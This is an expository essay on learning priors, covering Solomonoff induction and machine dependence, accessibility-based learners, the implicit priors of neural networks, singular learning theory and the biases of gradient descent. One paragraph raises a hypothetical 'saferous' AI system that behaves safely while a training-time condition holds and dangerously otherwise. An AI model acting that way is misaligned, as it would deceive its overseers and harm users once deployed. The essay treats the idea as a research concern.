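Computer scientists have tried to identify natural machines with a mathematical test. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no program for this string much shorter than a million bits, so its probability of printing the string from random input is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second universal machine, built like the one that favours ten zeros followed by ones, prints the string whenever its first input bit is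 0, so its probability of doing so is more than 1/2.

Müller noticed that the odd machine needs one bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the odd one. He proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to emulate. To turn this into weights, he imagined a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine, possibly a different one, would. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, and the walk moves to that machine, or to one of the two at random if both are universal. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, each machine's weight would be the share of time the walk spends at it. Averaging the machines' priors with these weights would give a single prior without anyone having to choose it.

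Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists over all universal machines. His proof uses an endless series of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which he compares to a computer virus. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃, and

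1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of following the series forever. The share of time it spends at any one machine shrinks to zero.

Some smaller collections of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the collection resets to one chosen machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. If the string has ten bits, the chosen machine gets a weight of at least 1/1,024. But somebody has to choose the string and the machine, and the weights depend on those choices.

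Müller also found a more general obstacle. If a collection of machines has a stationary distribution, it still has one after we relabel every machine's outputs, for example by exchanging all zeros and ones, with the probabilities attached to the new labels. A collection that contains all its relabelled versions must therefore give a string the same probability as infinitely many others. That probability can only be zero, so such a collection has no stationary distribution.

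Relabelling also arises in physics. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, a physicist has to encode it as a string, and can list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Müller concludes that this freedom must defeat every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine. His conclusion goes beyond his theorems, and someone with a good reason to prefer one encoding could resist it. But it is convincing for methods that treat all encodings alike. His reasoning resembles Titelbaum's argument, with strings in place of predicates.

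We could weaken the requirement and accept every machine that has short translators to and from some reference machine. If the limit is 100 bits, any two accepted machines can emulate each other with at most 200 bits, by going through the reference machine. But we would still have to choose the reference machine, and a grue-like one would also have machines within 100 bits of it. A limit loose enough to admit several real programming languages would probably also admit the machine that favours ten zeros followed by ones, since that is an ordinary machine with a small addition.

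### The universe as the machine

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This could give a reason to prefer green to grue that does not depend on vocabulary, because a grue detector probably needs a clock in addition to the light sensor that a green detector needs.

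The proposal still leaves choices open. Someone has to explain why volume matters rather than mass or energy, and how to read a message from the state of a physical object. We would also need to know a lot of physics to work out which machine is smallest. People learned physics from evidence, so they must already have had some way of choosing between hypotheses that fit the evidence.

According to Özkural, Solomonoff found a universal device that he considered objective, but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary feature of his method. On this view, a learner's existing knowledge enters through the choice of machine, so a chemist and a historian should use different machines because they know different things.

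### Mixing over machines

If no machine is the right one, a learner could give some weight to all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* develops this idea with a hyperprior, which is a prior over machines. If H(U) is the weight of machine U, the combined prior for a string x is

P(x) = Σ H(U) × M_U(x)

where M_U is Solomonoff's prior on machine U. The paper's main theorem shows that these mixtures are exactly the priors that single machines already provide. Any mixture over machines, with weights that a computer can approximate from below, is the Solomonoff prior of some one machine. Conversely, the prior of any machine is also a mixture of this kind.

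The proof of the converse shows how little mixing constrains the learner. It starts with any Solomonoff prior and any mixture. The prior already gives the mixture some small weight, because it gives weight to everything of this type. Removing half of that weight and rescaling the rest leaves another Solomonoff prior, almost identical to the original. A new mixture that puts nearly all its weight on this prior, and the small remainder on the old mixture, reproduces the original exactly. So a learner can mix over every machine and still keep nearly all the bias of a single one. The learner also can't weight all machines equally, because there are infinitely many.

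Mixing does let a learner transfer experience from one sequence to another. Suppose the learner sees many separate documents, all drawn from one machine's distribution. Its total excess loss over that distribution is less than log₂(1/H(U)) bits, which is about 10 bits if the hyperprior gives the machine a weight of one in a thousand. As documents accumulate, the weights shift towards machines that predict them well. But ambiguous photographs would not shift the weights between two machines that differ only in whether the grass rule or the animal rule is shorter.

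### Does shortness matter?

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method works. The usual definition of the method's priors uses tosses of a fair coin as a machine's input, but using a biased coin with suitable machines yields exactly the same class of priors. If the coin produces a one 90% of the time, a program of ten ones has a probability of about 35%, while an equally long program of ten zeros has a probability of one in ten billion. We can therefore describe the same prior as favouring short programs on one machine and as favouring something else on another.

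The prior guarantees convergence because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. This guarantee holds however we describe the prior, and Sterkenburg thinks Occam's razor adds nothing to it. The choice between hypotheses that fit the same data is therefore left unjustified, since giving weight to all of them does not determine how much weight each should have.

### Starting from what the observer knows

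Ebtekar and colleagues agree that "simplicity" can stand for any preference. They replace it with accessibility, an idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. No predictor is best among all those that exist mathematically, because for any data there is one that happens to contain the right answers. But we have no way to obtain most of these predictors. For example, a predictor that lists next year's sports results would do very well, but nobody can write it today. They therefore aim to do nearly as well as any accessible predictor.

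They measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest string that points to it. One way to point to *Hamlet* is to give the full text. A compressed file is shorter, if the reader has the software to open it. A command that downloads the play is shorter still, and for someone who knows the play by heart, "text of *Hamlet*" is enough. The length depends on the reader's information vantage point. A method is accessible if a short program can find or build it from that vantage point, given unlimited time and memory.

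More information does not always make things easier to find. The library in a Jorge Luis Borges story contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be about as complex as the book itself, so the library would not help someone looking for next year's results.

In the formal version, a universal machine U has two input tapes. One holds the program, and the other holds everything the observer knows, written as a string q, which might be a copy of the internet. M^q is Solomonoff's prior on this machine, with q available to every program. Using a language the observer already has adds little to a program's length, because q contains the language's interpreter.

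Their central theorem compares this learner with any rival predictor p. Let L be the total log loss on the data x, and let M^(p,q) be the same learner with the rival's code added to what it can consult. The information that p holds about x, beyond what is in q, is the amount by which reading p would reduce the learner's loss:

I^q(p : x) = L(M^q, x) − L(M^(p,q), x)

Theorem 3 then states that

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + constant

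where the constant depends only on U. The main step is short. A learner that can read the rival's code can run it with a short program, so L(M^(p,q), x) is at most L(p, x) plus a constant. Putting this into the definition gives the bound. It holds for every sequence x, with no assumption about where the data come from.

If x records 1,000 future tosses of a fair coin, the learner will lose about 1,000 bits on them. A rival with the results written into its code loses almost nothing, and the theorem allows this because the rival's code holds 1,000 bits of information about the data. If the rival's code instead contains a billion random digits unrelated to the tosses, its lead is at most the constant. Earlier bounds depended on the complexity of the rival's whole code, so they would have allowed a lead of billions of bits.

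Ebtekar and colleagues prove a result that restricts how far an engineer could get round the limit by designing a better predictor. If the engineer writes r bits of new code that builds a predictor from q and some random bits, the predictor will on average hold at most r bits of information about the data x, plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this bound by 20 bits is at most one in a million. To apply the result to human engineers, the researchers assume that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including an engineer's thinking.

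This approach also distinguishes between the functions f₁ and f₂, which fit the same three observations. We can easily write a method that selects f₁(x) = x from the single observation f(4) = 4. To select f₂ from that observation, a method would need information equivalent to the later observations.

The theorem covers only log loss, which lets an uncertain learner hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. If the learner must instead predict each bit as 0 or 1 and is penalized for each mistake, some sequence makes it wrong every time. At least one of the rules "always zero" and "always one" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, although neither uses any information about it.

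### Neutral, or relative to an observer?

The vantage point serves much of the purpose Goodman intended for a record of use. Anyone with a copy of the internet already has software for recognising green things, but would have to build a detector for grue. That makes green easier to reach, and gives the observer a reason to prefer it that goes beyond the form of its definition. But a community that had always spoken of grue would have a different q, and Theorem 3 would apply to its members just as well, so each group would have a guarantee against the rivals it could reach.

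So this prior relies partly on reasons that a learner could reject, and in that sense it is not neutral. It is closer to what Solomonoff wanted, with the observer's knowledge written on a separate tape that others can inspect. Two observers with the same information also get the same prior if they adopt the same reference machine by convention, though the theorem's constant depends on which machine they choose.

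Even a small constant matters when the data are ambiguous. On the first photograph of a cow on tarmac, a learner that favours the grass rule loses only about 6.6 bits more than one that favours the animal rule. If the constant is 10 bits, Theorem 3 allows this mistake even when the second learner has no extra information about the data.

The observer also has to decide which information counts as background. Suppose two learners use the same machine and have the same information, a long run of zeros. The first predicts the zeros one at a time, and its probability that the next bit is a one shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The second is given the zeros as background information before it starts, and its probability of a one never falls below some fixed positive level, however long the run. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the second learner is judged only on the bits still to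 come, so it has to allow for simple predictors that expect a one straight away.

The researchers suggest using the ideal learner to diagnose mistakes. Image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If the ideal learner would avoid this mistake with the same information, a better algorithm might avoid it too. If it would make the same mistake, the developers need to identify what they know about birds that the learner lacks, and supply it. The researchers also adapt grue to AI safety. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, a system trained on safe responses has also been trained on saferous ones. Nobody can run the ideal learner, so developers who want to know which lesson a system has learned must study the system itself.

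## What prior does a neural network have before training?

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and an adjustable constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. Training begins with random weights and changes them until the network fits its examples. The random weights imply a prior over functions, even though nobody writes one down. If we repeatedly drew new weights, the network would compute some functions more often than others.

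The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, so a function's prior probability, P(f), is the total probability of the settings that give it. A uniform distribution over weights can therefore be far from uniform over functions.

### A product of two weights

Suppose a very small network multiplies its input by a coefficient c, and c is the product of two weights, a and b, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The product is below t if a is below t, or if a is larger but b is below t/a. Adding up these cases gives

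P(ab < t) = t + ∫ (t/a) da = t(1 + ln(1/t))

where the integral runs from t to 1. The coefficient therefore falls below 0.01 with probability 0.01(1 + ln 100), or about 5.6%. If the coefficient itself were uniform, the probability would be 1%. At the other end, a coefficient above 0.9 has a probability of about 0.5%, compared with 10%. With a product of three weights, the chance of a coefficient below 0.01 rises to about 16%.

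More settings of the weights give coefficients near zero than near one, because a product is small if either factor is small but close to one only if both factors are. No one had to choose to favor small coefficients for this to happen. The cube factory poses the same problem, except that the customer there had no way to choose between length and volume, whereas here the computer draws a and b. The network's design determines which quantities get the flat distribution, and a different design would have given it to different quantities.

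To get a posterior from this prior, we can draw weights at random and keep only the settings that fit every training example. If settings that follow the grass rule are three times as common as settings that follow the animal rule, photographs of cows on grass will leave that ratio unchanged. (The next section compares this procedure with ordinary training.)

### Sampling networks on Boolean functions

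In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) estimated the prior of a network that takes seven bits and returns one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and used the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers drew 100 million sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution and recorded the function each set produced. Some functions came up repeatedly, which almost certainly would not have happened if all functions were equally likely.

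To measure complexity, the researchers wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a score based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which exploits repeated patterns. They found that probability falls roughly exponentially with this score K, in line with a bound of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. The bound resembles a result about universal machines that Leonid Levin published in 1974, known as the coding theorem. It says that the negative logarithm of the probability that a random program prints a string equals the string's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant that, as *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) notes, depends only on the machine. The bound for networks is weaker because it works in only one direction. It limits how probable a complex function can be, but some simple functions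 may be improbable too.

The score also depends on the order of the inputs. In the usual order, the function that copies the first bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses well. Shuffling the inputs would make the same function's string look random. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so the finding does not depend on this particular measure, but every such measure depends on some choice of how to describe functions.

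How fast the probability falls with complexity matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. The network came close to this when the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1. If the bias toward simplicity were slightly weaker, with probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a thousand times as probable as those with a complexity of 20.

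The researchers weakened the bias by raising the standard deviation of the initial weights to as much as 8. Large weights push a network of this kind into a chaotic regime, in which a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. Even with a standard deviation of 8, the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But there are so many more complex functions than simple ones that a random network was still far more likely to compute a complex function.

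Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the network with large initial weights generalized significantly worse than the one with small initial weights. It usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the network with small initial weights usually learned a simpler one. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

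Results on real images were similar. The researchers trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on 5,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Networks with larger initial weights or more layers made more errors on new images. The researchers measured complexity here by estimating how densely the boundaries between categories are packed around the images. Larger initial weights also made complex functions more probable by this measure.

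Varying the strength of the bias towards simplicity was useful because comparing different kinds of network would have left many other explanations open. But changing the initial weights also changes where training starts, so these experiments alone do not isolate the effect of the prior. The researchers also could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

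### Which networks favour simple functions?

Not every network has this bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many network designs and plotted each network's output over a grid of points, which gives a greyscale picture when there are two inputs. They scored each function by the average frequency of the waves that make it up, the average order of the polynomials that make it up, and a Lempel-Ziv measure like Mingard's. The three scores were closely correlated.

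Networks with the popular ReLU activation function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. This is partly because doubling the weights and constant of a ReLU unit doubles its output without changing the shape of the curve, whereas doubling those of a tanh unit makes the curve steeper. Mingard and colleagues likewise found that larger initial weights barely changed the prior of a ReLU network.

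Other parts of the design also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, made complexity almost independent of the size of the weights. Multiplying one set of internal values by another raised complexity. Layer width had no effect, so a wider network can represent more functions but has the same preference among levels of complexity.

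Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its weights directly set the strength of waves at every frequency, so random weights produce pictures that look like white noise. The network can be trained like any other, but the researchers found it useless in practice because it has no preference that would help it on new inputs. This is close to the result for a prior that gives every function equal weight, although the network is neutral only about frequencies.

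They found a similar bias in an untrained copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For each of 1,000 sequences, they drew new weights, supplied one random token (a word or part of a word) and let the model produce 100 more. The sequences were fairly compressible on average, though how compressible depended on the activation function. Most of the study's other networks were small. The researchers also note that their scores miss much of what distinguishes one network's pictures from another's. Two designs can have the same average complexity and still favour different functions.

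### What a complexity score can miss

*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of score matters. Fink studied a machine in which every unit computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all the units in the layer below. The smallest interesting case has two input bits, two units that each take both bits as input, and a top unit that takes the outputs of those two. Each unit can compute any of 16 functions, so there are 16³, or 4,096, ways to set up the machine, but the machine as a whole can compute only 16 functions.

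Suppose the top unit returns 1 for j of the four combinations it can receive. The lower units are random, so for each setting of the input bits they pass up any of the four combinations with equal probability. Each of the machine's four outputs is therefore 1 with probability j/4, and all four are 1 with probability (j/4)⁴. Averaging over the 16 possible top units gives

P(always 1) = 680/4,096 ≈ 17%

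whereas equal weights on the 16 functions would give about 6%. The function that always returns 0 has the same probability, so a third of random machines ignore their input. With another layer the proportion is about half, and with one more it is 62%. Any imbalance between zeros and ones tends to grow as it passes through the layers, and once either has disappeared it cannot come back.

Fink (2026), in *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, measures a function's complexity only by how many of its outputs are ones. Functions with nearly all zeros or nearly all ones count as simple because few functions are like that. For a machine with k inputs, the bias towards simple functions grows with depth until it peaks at a depth proportional to 2^k. Beyond that, the two constant functions (all zeros and all ones) come to dominate. With 20 inputs, 2^k is about a million, so a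 machine of ordinary depth would not reach that point.

However, two functions that output the same number of ones are always equally probable in this machine. In the smallest case, copying the first bit has a probability of about 4%, and so does returning 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, although most people would call copying simpler. Such a machine therefore can't learn to copy a bit from examples. Its prediction for a new input depends only on how many ones and zeros are in the training outputs, not on which inputs they came with. If half of the training outputs are ones, it gives every new input a 50% chance of producing a 1.

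So a prior can favour simple functions exponentially, on a reasonable measure, and still be useless for learning most rules. Ordinary networks probably have an advantage over Fink's machine. Their units apply a continuous function to a weighted sum of inputs, so similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, whereas a random Boolean function sets its output for each combination of inputs independently.

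### How a large network can act like a small one

Another approach measures a function's complexity by the size of the smallest network that computes it. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, suppose that a small "teacher" network produced the labels, and that the weights of a larger "student" network are redrawn at random until it fits every label. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero.

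Suppose the networks have ten inputs, one hidden layer and one output, without adjustable constants. The teacher has three hidden units and the student has 100, so the student has 100 × 11 = 1,100 weights. With four possible values for each weight, any particular setting has a probability of 2^(−2,200). But the student can reproduce the teacher without getting all 1,100 weights right. Three of its hidden units need the same 33 weights as the teacher's. Each of the other 97 only needs an output weight of zero, and then its ten input weights can be anything. That fixes 130 weights, so

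P(student matches teacher) ≥ 4^(−130) = 2^(−260)

The function gets far more weight than it would if the student had to match 1,100 separate weights.

Buzaglo and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about new cases. If p is the probability that a random student matches the teacher, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student's error rate is below ε once the number of training examples exceeds

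[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

In this case, about 1,900 training examples are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. A standard bound that counts all the networks the student could be requires about 15,300. In deeper networks, extra width adds more to the number of examples needed, because an unused unit may have to be disconnected from several units in the next layer. Giving each unit a multiplier that can be zero reduces that increase, since one zero then switches off the whole unit.

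The guarantee holds only if a small teacher exists, and usually nobody can check whether one does. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that if a teacher with about 159,000 weights could label the images in the ImageNet collection, their bound for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, would match its error rate of about 25% on those images. They could not establish whether such a teacher exists. Like the earlier guarantees, this one covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, so it does not exclude the grass rule.

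The advantage also depends on how the weights encode functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of 1,000 random bits, where the computer ignores everything after an "end" marker. A program that takes 20 bits, including the marker, then has a probability of 2^(−20), as in Solomonoff's prior. But if programs are drawn uniformly from a list that leaves out the ignored bits and includes each valid program once, short programs have no advantage. The bias towards small networks likewise comes from weights that don't affect the network's output, and a design without such redundancy could lose it.

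### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a general theory of how redundancy affects Bayesian learning, known as singular learning theory. As Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains, its central quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model and prior together give to the data:

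F = −log ∫ π(w) P(D | w) dw

Here w is a setting of the weights and π(w) is its prior density. The free energy is the total log loss of a learner with this prior, so a lower value means the model and prior predicted the data better.

For a large number of observations n, the free energy is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

where L is the average loss of the best setting of the weights. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and m, its multiplicity, is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. Both describe how much of the prior's weight lies on settings that are almost as good as the best. The share of the prior on settings whose expected loss is within t of the minimum shrinks, as t goes to zero, in proportion to

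t^λ × (log(1/t))^(m − 1)

If a setting's loss is 1/n higher than the best setting's on each observation, its total loss after n observations is about one unit higher. By then the data have mostly ruled out settings much worse than this. The share of settings that remains is therefore about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that share is the λ log n term in the formula. A smaller λ means more settings remain.

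If a model has d parameters and a single best setting, the loss usually grows with the square of the distance from that setting. The settings whose loss is within t of the minimum fill a region about √t across in each of d directions. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ is d/2. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) notes that this gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models. In a neural network, the best settings often form curves or surfaces, some of which cross one another, and λ is typically smaller than d/2.

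The product of two weights, ab, is a simple case. If the true coefficient is zero, the expected loss is proportional to (ab)², so it is below t when ab is below roughly √t. By the earlier formula, the prior probability of this is about √t(1 + ln(1/√t)). So λ is 1/2 rather than d/2 = 1, and m is 2 because of the logarithm. The extra factor of 1 + ln 100 in the opening example comes from the same logarithm.

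Degenerate solutions, where many changes to the weights make no difference, can have a much lower learning coefficient λ than others. For example, a unit might compute a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). If the right output is always zero, it is enough for a to be near zero, and λ is 1/2. If the right coefficients are not zero, both ab₁ and ab₂ have to be close to particular values, and λ is 1. When a larger network has two groups of solutions that fit equally well, with learning coefficients of 1/2 and 1, the odds in favour of the first group grow in proportion to √n, so they increase tenfold as n goes from 100 to 10,000 observations.

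The earlier result that ambiguous data leave the odds between two rules unchanged still holds for two exact functions. But each group also contains networks that only approximate its rule, and the data count against those that approximate it badly. If approximations to the grass rule tend to fit the photographs better than approximations to the animal rule, then more photographs of cows on grass will favour the grass rule. This effect comes from how the network encodes the two rules, and would be the same if the animal rule were the right one.

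For a network with one hidden layer, Watanabe (2000), in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, gives an upper limit on λ. Suppose the network has M inputs, N outputs and K hidden units, that K₀ hidden units would be enough to represent the true function, and that the prior is positive everywhere. Then

λ ≤ ½[K₀(M + N + 1) + (K − K₀) × min(M + 1, N)]

For a network with ten inputs, one output and 100 hidden units, and a true function that needs only three of those units, this limit on λ is 66.5. The network has 1,200 parameters, counting a constant for each hidden unit, so d/2 is 600. As in the teacher-student example, each unneeded unit counts as one parameter instead of twelve, because setting its output weight to zero is enough to remove its effect. The expected excess loss on a new observation is roughly λ/n, so after 10,000 observations it is at most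 about 0.007, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary model with as many parameters.

### A Jeffreys prior on the weights

A statistician could replace the usual distribution of random weights with a Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. In the one-hidden-layer networks that Watanabe studied, this determinant is zero exactly when a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. The Jeffreys prior therefore has zero density at the degenerate settings that gave simple functions their advantage.

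Watanabe proved that this removes the advantage. λ is at most d/2 with a positive prior, but with the Jeffreys prior it is either greater than d/2 or equal to d/2 with a multiplicity of 1. For the one-hidden-layer network, it is exactly d/2 if the network can represent the true function. In the example above, λ rises from at most 66.5 to 600, even though three hidden units would still be enough. Watanabe concludes that the Jeffreys prior is "useful for model selection, but not for generalization". It penalizes every unneeded parameter in full, which helps a statistician identify how many units the true function needs but makes the large network predict worse.

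For some networks the rule gives no prior at all. If the output is abx plus noise of constant size, the Fisher information matrix is proportional to

[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

and its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 for every a and b. The reason is that we can always double one weight and halve the other without changing the output. ReLU networks have the same redundancy, since we can double the weights and constant that feed a unit and halve the weights that lead out of it. A statistician could remove the redundancy by applying the rule to the coefficient c = ab instead. That gives a flat prior over c and brings the chance of a coefficient below 0.01 back down from 5.6% to 1%.

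Jeffreys's rule makes the prior here independent of the parameterization, as intended. But a network's bias towards small networks comes from its parameterization, so a prior that is neutral in Jeffreys's sense lacks that bias. Whether this is a loss depends on the task. If the true function needs all 100 hidden units, the usual prior's bias towards small networks gives it no advantage.

These theorems describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so the formulas may be poor approximations for them.

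### Reference priors for limited data

Bernardo's reference priors also assume unlimited data. In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) instead choose the prior that maximizes the expected information from the amount of data available. For one coin toss, this prior allows only two-headed and two-tailed coins, which seems absurd, but they argue that the same behaviour is useful in models with many parameters.

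Scientific models often have a few parameters that strongly affect the predictions and many that barely matter. When the data cannot determine a parameter's value, the prior that Mattingly and colleagues recommend puts weight only on the edges of the parameter's range. At an edge, where a reaction rate might be zero or infinite, the model reduces to one with fewer parameters. The prior therefore selects a simpler model when data are scarce. It approaches the Jeffreys prior as the data increase.

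Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, argue that using the Jeffreys prior too early causes enormous bias in such models, because parameters with no visible effect still influence it. A small example makes this clear. Suppose one parameter c, between 0 and 1, can be measured directly. Twenty others, u₁ to u₂₀, also lie between 0 and 1, but each affects the data only through a tiny quantity εcuᵢ, far below the measurement error. If the measurement errors have a constant size, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to

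(εc)^20

and constant in the other parameters. The probability that c is below 1/2 is then (1/2)^21, or about one in two million. The size of ε makes no difference, so twenty effects that nobody can detect produce near certainty about the one parameter that matters. Abbott and Machta add that a typical model would need an impossibly large increase in data before the Jeffreys prior became appropriate.

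*Deep Reference Priors* (Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari, 2022) applies the finite-data approach to neural networks that classify images. It chooses the prior that maximizes the information the labels would provide about the weights. For a given image, this information is the uncertainty of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. It is largest when individual networks are confident but disagree. With very few examples, the resulting prior puts more probability on simple networks.

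Computing this prior requires no labels, so Gao and colleagues could build it from unlabelled images. The resulting classifiers worked well even with very few labelled examples per category. They also used labelled data from a related task to build a prior for a new one. For the cow classifier, the prior's usefulness depends on which photographs are used to build it. If they include cows on tarmac, the method gives weight to networks that disagree about those photographs, and a single label can then do much to decide between them. But if every cow stands on grass, the method, like any reference prior, has no basis for dividing the weight between the grass rule and the animal rule.

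## Does gradient descent add a preference of its own?

Drawing random weights until a network fits all its training examples would take far too long for most tasks, so developers use gradient descent instead. It starts from one setting of the weights, then repeatedly calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A large network usually has many interpolating solutions, which are settings of the weights that fit every training example. Gradient descent leads to one of them, and it may favour some kinds of solution more than random drawing would.

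### The smallest weights that fit

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If the model has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights usually fit equally well. Suppose the error on an example is the squared difference between the label and the prediction. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to that difference times that weight's input, so every step adds a multiple of the example's inputs to the weights. If the weights all start at zero, their final setting w is a sum of multiples of the training inputs.

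We can write any other solution as w + d, where d is a change that leaves every training prediction the same. This means that d is at right angles to every training input, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras's theorem,

|w + d|² = |w|² + |d|²

so every other solution has a larger sum of squared weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, as if somebody had added a very slight penalty for large ones.

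Which solution is smallest depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a cow classifier receives two scores for each photograph. The animal score is 1 if the photograph shows a cow-shaped animal and −1 if not, and the grass score does the same for grass. The label is 1 for "cow" and −1 for "no cow". In the training photographs both scores always equal the label, so any two weights that add up to 1 will fit. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights at the same rate and stops at 1/2 each. For a cow on tarmac, the prediction is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, halfway between the two labels.

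Now suppose the developer multiplies the grass score by 10. The weights fit if

w₁ + 10w₂ = 1

and each step changes the grass weight w₂ ten times as much as the animal weight w₁. Training ends at w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. The grass score is now 10, so it contributes 100/101 of the prediction, and the prediction for a cow on tarmac is 1/101 − 100/101, or about −0.98. The classifier answers "no cow". If the developer had multiplied the animal score by 10 instead, it would have answered "cow" just as firmly. The photographs contain the same information in all three cases.

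This is the cube factory problem again, with the units of the inputs in place of length and volume. Developers often rescale inputs to vary by the same amount, which would give each score half the credit here, but that choice is also a convention. Inside a deep network, the features are the outputs of earlier layers, and developers don't set their scale directly.

### Other optimizers and other parameterizations

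Changing the training method changes the solution it finds. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the example with the rescaled grass score, both weights grow at about the same rate and end at 1/11, so grass contributes 10/11 of the prediction instead of 100/101.

The parameterization also matters. Suppose each coefficient is a product of two weights, as in the small network of the previous section, and all the weights start at 0.01. Each weight's step is then also proportional to the other weight in its product, so the pair grows faster as it gets larger. If the steps are small, the animal score ends up contributing about 0.02% of the prediction, compared with 1% in the ordinary linear model. Both models can represent the same predictions with positive coefficients, but training divides the prediction differently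 among the inputs.

Step size can rule out some solutions. If a network outputs the product of its two weights, a and b, and the target is 1, then a = b = 1 fits, and so does a = 10 with b = 0.1. The error rises steeply around the second solution, so too long a step overshoots to a point with a larger error. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle only where a² + b² is below 20, which excludes the second solution. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* reports research on how such instabilities favour flatter solutions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the error. The two solutions in this example compute the same function, so a preference for flatness doesn't affect the predictions, but in larger networks it might.

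### When training reproduces the prior

Gradient descent adds nothing to the prior when a linear model's starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for every weight. Training never changes the part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training predictions, so the weights end at the smallest solution plus that part. The trained weights then have exactly the distribution we would get by drawing weights from the starting distribution and keeping those that fit the training data. With the rescaled grass score and a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of training runs would still recognise the cow on tarmac, compared with fewer than one in a million at a standard deviation of 0.1.

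Researchers disagree about how closely this holds for networks with several layers. The volume hypothesis says that it nearly does. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that, apart from the error itself, the volume of different regions of weight space mainly determines what kind of network gradient descent produces. These regions need not be large individually, since many small regions with similar performance can together take up most of the volume, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out.

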